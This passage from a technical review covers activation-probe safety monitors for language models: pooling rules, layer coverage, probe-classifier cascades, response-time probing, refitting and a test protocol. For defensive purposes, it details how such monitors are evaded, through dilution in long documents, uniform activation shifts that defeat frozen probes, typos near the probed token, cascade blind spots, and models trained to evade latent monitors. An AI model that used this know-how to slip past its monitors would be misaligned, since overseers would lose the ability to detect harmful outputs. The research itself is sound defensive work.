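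They also tried training a probe directly on its highest score so far, which matches how a streaming monitor works. Each training step then corrects the probe only at the highest-scoring token, which can make learning difficult. At least on this set of attacks, this probe did worse than one trained with weights spread over several high-scoring tokens.

### Pressure from training

The comparisons so far all concern changes to the text, but a model can also learn to lower a monitor's score through reinforcement learning. Wehner and Fritz, citing another group's work, report that attention and max-pooled probes resist this pressure better than standard linear probes.

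However, selective pooling doesn't protect against a uniform shift. Adding the same vector c to every activation changes the mean, the maximum and the highest rolling mean by w · c. In a simple attention probe, it changes every attention logit by q · c. The attention weights stay the same because they depend only on differences between logits, so the probe's output changes by v · c. The shortcut that defeated the frozen linear probes in the harmfulness experiments can therefore also defeat a frozen probe of any of these kinds.

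If selective probes do hold up better, it may be because they are harder to optimize against. Lowering the score at any token slightly lowers a mean, but a maximum falls only when the highest score does, and another token may then have the highest score. This explanation is untested, and it applies only to probes that stay fixed.

### Reading more layers

A linear probe on all layers uses the same weights for every text, so comparing it with a single-layer probe shows the effect of covering more layers, not of selectivity.

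Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared probes that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of stored attacks got past the all-layer probe, and probes on fewer layers did worse. Because the probes had the same refusal rate, this comparison is more reliable than one between miss rates measured at different refusal rates.

Wider coverage could help because a disguise may remove the signal from only some layers. If a probe draws equally on four layers and a disguise removes the signal from one, the gap between harmful and harmless scores shrinks by a quarter, while a probe that reads only that layer loses the whole gap. But nobody had designed the stored attacks to confuse particular layers, so the result could also come from better recognition of harmful content in general.

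Tests without attacks make that second explanation less obvious. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* compared probes on all layers with probes on a single layer, four-fifths of the way through the model. On six sets of trivia questions, their AUROCs were usually within a point of each other. Reading all layers helped mainly when the alternative was a badly chosen early layer. Extra layers may help only when inputs differ from the training data, as jailbreaks do. These two studies can't settle this because harmful conversations and trivia questions are too different.

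The Anthropic result has some limits. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they did not test the very long inputs on which mean pooling fails. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, which they say may understate attack success. Their best probe had the same refusal rate as the text classifiers on WildChat, which represents general traffic, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which most resemble attacks.

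Restricting what a monitor reads has clearer risks. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read only a short window at the start of a reply. When harmful content came after the window, the probe on one model never fired, and about half of the attacks succeeded. The probe on another model stopped every attack but also flagged every harmless case. For the first model, a probe at layer 1 looked best on the training data, but one at layer 11 worked better on new data.

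### Which monitor for which kind of loss?

The answer depends on what weakens the signal.

| Monitor | Changes to the text | Training against the score | Routine model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | Easiest to dilute, and missed the most disguised attacks at strict thresholds | A uniform shift defeats a frozen probe | An old direction can become misaligned |
| Maximum or short windows | Hard to dilute, but prone to false alarms and weak on evidence spread thinly over a text | Also exposed to a uniform shift, though max-pooled probes reportedly hold up better | Same risk as the mean |
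| Attention | Better than the mean on the Gemini set, but can fail on texts much longer than its training examples | Also exposed to a uniform shift, though reportedly more resistant | Both the values and the weights can go wrong |
| Last token only | Depends on the model carrying the signal to that token | A signal at other tokens can survive unread | Often fails after fine-tuning, but realignment can repair it |
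| Single layer | Did worse than all layers on stored jailbreaks | A signal in other layers can survive unread | Often fails after fine-tuning, but realignment can repair it |

The entry for attention after model updates is calculated, not measured in an experiment. In the earlier example, the harmful tokens had an attention logit 3 higher than the harmless ones, so each got about 20 times the weight. If an update rotates the activations by 35° away from a query that was well aligned with them, the gap shrinks to about 2.46 and the ratio to about 12. Even if the values stay correct, the probe can then catch the ten-token passage among at most 525 harmless tokens, down from 904. A mean has no learned token weights for an update to disrupt, but even before the update it would have missed the passage among more than 45 harmless tokens.

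Duan's tests of model updates mostly used last-token probes, so they don't show whether real attention probes are more fragile than other probes. Answering that would require fitting several pooling rules to the same model and testing them all after the same update.

The most useful missing experiment on evasion through changes to the text would give every monitor the same activations, small neural network and training data, and vary only the pooling. Each monitor would need its own attacker, with equal time and access, because a fixed set of disguises doesn't measure how easily someone could find a new one. The researchers would have to match false positive rates separately for ordinary prompts, long documents and legitimate requests that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of all-layer probes as a limitation of their study, so it is also unknown whether the advantages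 of selective pooling and wider layer coverage would combine.

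## How can a defender leave fewer positions unread?

The most direct way is to probe all layers and pool over every token. Probing all layers adds almost no computation, and it let fewer stored jailbreaks through than probing fewer layers did. With pooling, the result no longer depends on any single token. A developer who wants to keep a single-token probe can still choose a better token.

*Latent Undertow* shows how much the choice of position can matter. Its probe for malicious prompts read the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B and caught 97.4% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. About three typos per message, mostly near the end, cut the detection rate to 85.4%. A small neural network reading the same token lost just as much, so a more powerful classifier didn't help. The researchers then appended about 30 tokens of fixed text to the message, trained the probe to read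 the end of that text, and removed the text before the model answered. This probe caught 98.65% of the malicious prompts with typos, only 0.6 percentage points fewer than without them.

Processing the extra text took less than 4 milliseconds for one request and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the processor handled 32 requests at once. The extra text works because a typo's effect fades over the next few tokens, so it mainly protects against disturbances close to the token the probe reads. Errors spread over the whole message are harder to handle. With a typo in every second word, attention and MultiMax probes that read the entire message lost nearly 4 points, and a probe that averaged a small neural network's token scores lost almost 17.

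A developer can also read different activations at the same position. Most probes read the residual stream, but He and colleagues found that probes consistently did better on the separate outputs of the attention or feed-forward steps. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that signs of harm can persist inside a model even when a jailbreak succeeds. Its detector keeps the places where activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap least, then combines the strongest readings. This takes one pass through the model. However, the detector chooses those places using known examples, so it could overlook a place that matters only for a new kind of attack.

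### Combining a probe with a text classifier

A separate text classifier doesn't read the guarded model's activations, so a signal that moves or changes its encoding inside that model has no effect on it. In Anthropic's production system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combine the two scores like this:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange at −2 and the text classifier scores it at +6, the final score is 1.6. With a threshold of 0, the system flags the exchange, which the probe alone would have missed.

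On stored red-teaming attempts, a probe combined with a small text classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. It also beat a pair of text classifiers that took more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute this to the probe's errors being more independent. They chose each pair's weights on the same attempts they used to compare the pairs, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it is. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the result.

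The probe has a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier 0.45, but each one's influence on the decisions also depends on how widely its scores vary. If the classifier's scores vary twice as much as the probe's, the classifier has more influence despite its lower weight.

Adding the scores also lets a confident mistake by one component cancel a correct result from the other. With a probe score of +3 and a classifier score of −5, the final score is −0.6, and the system misses an exchange that the probe would have caught. Flagging whenever either score is high would prevent this but cause more false alarms. Neither rule helps when the probe and the classifier both fail on the same input. This can happen with long documents, because dilution also affects models that read text.

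### What a cascade never checks

Running a text classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so developers often use a cascade, where only suspicious cases reach the second stage. Anthropic ran its production cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. The first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the full cascade flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's earlier pair of separate classifiers.

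The probe escalated about 110 exchanges for every one that the system would have refused. To match the system's refusal rate on its own, the probe would need a much higher threshold. A cascade can improve coverage because a low escalation threshold lets the second stage also examine exchanges with a weak or partly diluted signal.

Kramár and colleagues at Google used a cascade that treats a case as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, treats it as harmful if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score falls in between. Deferring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, and deferring more cases beyond a certain point raised the error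 again.

In both systems, a case that the first stage passes as harmless never reaches the second. Suppose the probe escalates scores above −1. The exchange with a probe score of −2 and a classifier score of +6 would then get through, because the classifier would never run. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful cases and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the cascade's miss rate is:

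m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With m₁ at 5% and m₂ at 10%, the cascade misses 14.5%. Even a perfect second stage would leave the miss rate at 5%.

Lowering the threshold can't fix a first stage whose score barely changes when harmful content is present. In the earlier example of a request buried in 900,000 tokens of code, the mean score was −0.4994 with the request and −0.5 without it. Any threshold low enough to escalate that prompt would also escalate a large share of the harmless long prompts.

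Ranking measures such as AUROC can hide this problem. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied probes on four families of open models. They built a cascade that kept 99% of the AUROC of a panel of safety models while escalating 35% of cases. They did not measure the share of unsafe cases it caught, and they chose the 35% setting using the same results they report.

A developer can look for missed cases by sending the second stage a random sample of the traffic that the first stage passed. If one passed exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten harmful exchanges. That might be enough to reveal a serious gap, but it's too few to measure the miss rate precisely, and the second stage would miss some of them.

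### Reading while the model answers

A monitor that reads only the prompt must classify the request before the model has written anything. One that also reads the answer can use the activations at every new token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a probe that does this and found that some disguised requests became detectable only after the model had started to respond.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, a June 2026 study, argued for such response-time probing. It proposed stopping the model if a probe on the first few tokens of the answer detected harm. In November 2026, its author reported that errors in the evaluation code had left the empirical results unsupported. This includes the results for probes that read only a short window at the start of a reply, so those results are no longer evidence for or against that design.

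According to the study's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on the experiments, a monitor that compares activations at one layer with a harmless reference can't catch an input whose activations match that reference. This is nearly true by definition, and it also applies to a monitor that repeats the comparison at every token of the answer. The argument explains why a single check on the prompt can fail, but not how often it does or how much a second check would help.

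Li and colleagues provide some evidence on the second question. They trained probes to predict whether a model's response would be unsafe, using activations from the middle of the prompt, the last token of the prompt, the first token of the response, or an average over the first eight tokens of the response. Switching from the best prompt probe to the best response probe changed AUROC by −0.003 to +0.009, a negligible change.

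That comparison was flawed because the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. In a separate study without these problems, probes at the last token of the prompt predicted unsafe responses well, with an AUROC of 0.983 on a Llama model and 0.889 to 0.938 on three others. That study did not compare these probes with probes that read the answer.

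A probe's training target also matters. One request in the study asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests scored the exchange 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses scored it 0.069. Both scores were correct, because the request was harmful and the response was safe. A company could use the probe for unsafe responses to stop harmful answers, but it would need the probe for harmful requests to find users who repeatedly ask for harmful content.

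Reading the answer probably helps most when the prompt looks harmless or contains only part of the evidence. He et al. designed a probe that runs while the model answers and looks for evidence in several windows of text. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong streaming probes did. This shows that better pooling helps a streaming probe, but doesn't measure the benefit of reading the answer.

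A harmful passage can come late in an answer, so the probe has to keep reading to the end, which raises the risk of a false alarm. The user may also see part of the answer before the probe detects harm. The developer can prevent this by delaying the text slightly, but that slows down every response.

### Refitting probes and keeping some out of training

A model update may change how a position encodes the signal, so developers should test the old probe on labeled examples after every update, reset its threshold and refit it if it has become less accurate. This doesn't have to take much data. Wehner and Fritz trained each of their toxicity probes on 500 examples and used 50 more to set its threshold. Developers with fewer labels can try to repair the old probe with unlabeled activations, as Duan did, but they still need labeled examples to check the result.

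Some probes still work after a model update without refitting. Probes that He et al. trained on the original models reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on versions that had learned to communicate in ciphers. Testing the old probe after an update can save the developer from refitting it unnecessarily, provided that the test measures misses at the deployed threshold as well as AUROC.

When refitting a nonlinear probe, it helps to train several copies from different random starting points and keep the one that does best on validation data. Kramár and colleagues found that this reduced the weighted error by 0.008 on average, compared with using a typical copy. Changing the design made a larger difference, with a typical error of 0.064 for the linear mean probe and 0.025 for the best design.

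Developers also need to fit probes at other tokens and layers, because refitting at the old position can't recover a signal that is no longer there. The training examples matter too. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) found that refitting on ordinary activations restored little detection in a model that had learned to evade its monitors, while refitting on the evasive cases restored nearly all of it. But developers need some other way to catch those cases before they can train on them.

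Developers who use a probe's score in training also need held-out probes, like those of Wehner and Fritz. If the training probe gets worse while the held-out probes stay accurate, the model has probably learned to evade that probe. If all of them get worse, the model's representation has changed more broadly, and refitting the probes can show whether the signal is still readable.

A held-out probe stays independent only as long as nobody uses its score to choose between training runs or decide when to stop training. Such choices favor models that happen to score well on that probe, even though it is not part of the training loss. Held-out probes should also differ in where they read. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes all read layer 20, so they could not have detected a signal that survived only in another layer.

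Wehner and Fritz conclude from single runs on one small model that training against many probes at once is largely unnecessary if developers can refit probes afterward. Even so, held-out probes are easy to keep, and they can warn developers earlier than a probe fitted only after training.

### Training on difficult examples

Adversarial training trains a probe or model on difficult or deliberately altered examples so that it learns to handle them. For probes, the simplest version adds such examples to the training data. *Latent Undertow* retrained the last-token probe on messages with random combinations of typing errors. The probe then caught 93.8% of the malicious prompts with errors, up from 85.4%, and did no worse on clean ones. Retraining recovered 8.4 of the 12 points lost to the errors, but moving the probe to the end of the added text recovered more, even without typing errors in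 the training data.

Training a probe on harmless examples that are hard to tell from attacks can reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes for prompt injection, in which text from a webpage or document contains instructions meant to take control of an AI agent. The researchers trained a probe on attacks, harmless counterparts of the attack conversations ("clean twins"), and harmless text that looks like an attack. In the applications used for training, this probe flagged a median of 17% of clean twins, while a standard probe flagged 80%. In new applications, the figures were 6% and 70%.

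The improvement in catching attacks was less consistent. In familiar applications, the new probe stopped 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded, compared with 79% for the standard one. In new applications, it stopped 82%, compared with 80%. Matched examples therefore seem to teach a probe what to ignore more reliably than they teach it to recognize attacks in new applications.

Extra examples don't always help with unfamiliar harmless text either. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) retrained two text-based detectors with up to 419 harmless prompts that contained security-related language. This removed false alarms on similar prompts the researchers had curated, but not on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. The detectors weren't probes, so the result may not apply to probes, but it is a good reason to test a retrained probe on data its developers didn't write.

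Developers can also train the guarded model itself. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes latent adversarial training, which looks for changes to a model's activations that would make it behave badly, then trains the model to behave well despite them. If f(x) is the activation for text x, y is the desired answer and δ is the change, training chooses the model's weights θ to minimize:

Σ max_δ loss(θ; f(x) + δ, y)

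The maximum is taken over changes within a set limit, to find the most damaging one, and the sum runs over all the training examples. Earlier versions used 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) found that a lightweight version works best when it covers a window of tokens at the end of the text and avoids very late layers.

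Latent adversarial training makes the model's answers safer but doesn't directly improve the monitor. It also changes the model, so developers have to recheck their probes afterward.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also tests two standard kinds of jailbreak on models trained against continuously updated probes. The models trained against the larger set of probes gave little harmful help under either kind, and the Llama version did better than the original Llama 3, which had conventional safety training. The paper describes this as a proof of concept because the attacks weren't adapted to its method, and an attacker who knew about the training might do better.

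### A test protocol

The following steps test for unread positions and help identify the cause of a failure.

1. Put the same harmful requests at the start, middle and end of harmless documents. Keep a version of each document without the request and another with a harmless request that looks similar.
2. Repeat the test at several lengths, up to the longest input the monitor will face. Harmful and harmless documents should have the same lengths. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the length of the response alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama.
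3. Set the threshold to give the same false positive rate at every length, then count the misses. Also report what happens with the single threshold planned for deployment.
4. Keep every copy of a request on the same side of the split between training and test data, and hold out entire datasets. In *Latent Undertow*, the single-token probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts when the training and test data came from the same sources, but only 38.9% when the test data came from a dataset it hadn't seen. The false positive rate was 1% in both cases.
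5. After a failure, refit the probe at the same position. If that doesn't help, fit new probes at other tokens and layers.
6. Report an interval for every rate. Copies of one request aren't independent, so adding more copies is no substitute for more requests.

Suppose a developer tests a last-token probe at layer 40 of an 80-layer model. The test uses 200 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless documents at each length. The developer sets the threshold to flag 20 of those documents, so the measured false positive rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. The table shows how many of the 200 requests the probe catches in this invented example.

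| Document length | Request at the start | Request in the middle | Request at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 184 (92%) | 182 (91%) | 186 (93%) |
| 10,000 tokens | 168 (84%) | 166 (83%) | 182 (91%) |
| 100,000 tokens | 58 (29%) | 54 (27%) | 164 (82%) |

In the longest documents, the probe catches 82% of requests at the end (interval 76% to 87%) but only 29% of requests at the start (interval 23% to 36%). A test with short documents, or with requests only at the end, would have missed most of this problem.

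The developer then trains new probes on 100 of the requests, each placed at the start of one of the longest documents, and tests them on the other 100. All the new probes have a false positive rate of 1%. A refitted last-token probe at layer 40 catches 33 of the 100 test requests, so a changed encoding isn't the main problem. New last-token probes at layers 20 and 60 catch 30 and 41. But a probe that reads the request's own tokens at layer 40 catches 90, with an interval of 83% to 94%. The signal is still in the model, but little of it reaches the last token in a form that a linear probe can read.

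If the refitted probe at layer 40 had caught 90 requests, the signal would still have been at the last token, and refitting would have been enough. If every new probe had failed, the information might have been lost or taken a form that linear probes can't detect.

In this case, the developer needs a monitor that reads all the tokens. In real use, the request could be anywhere in the document, so the developer tries a rolling mean over the whole document. This catches 176 of the 200 requests at the start of the longest documents, up from 58, but it also flags 24 of 200 documents that contain a harmless lookalike request, up from 8. Sending flagged documents to a text classifier could remove many of these false alarms, but the classifier might also miss some of the 176 real requests, so the developer has to rerun the test on the complete system.
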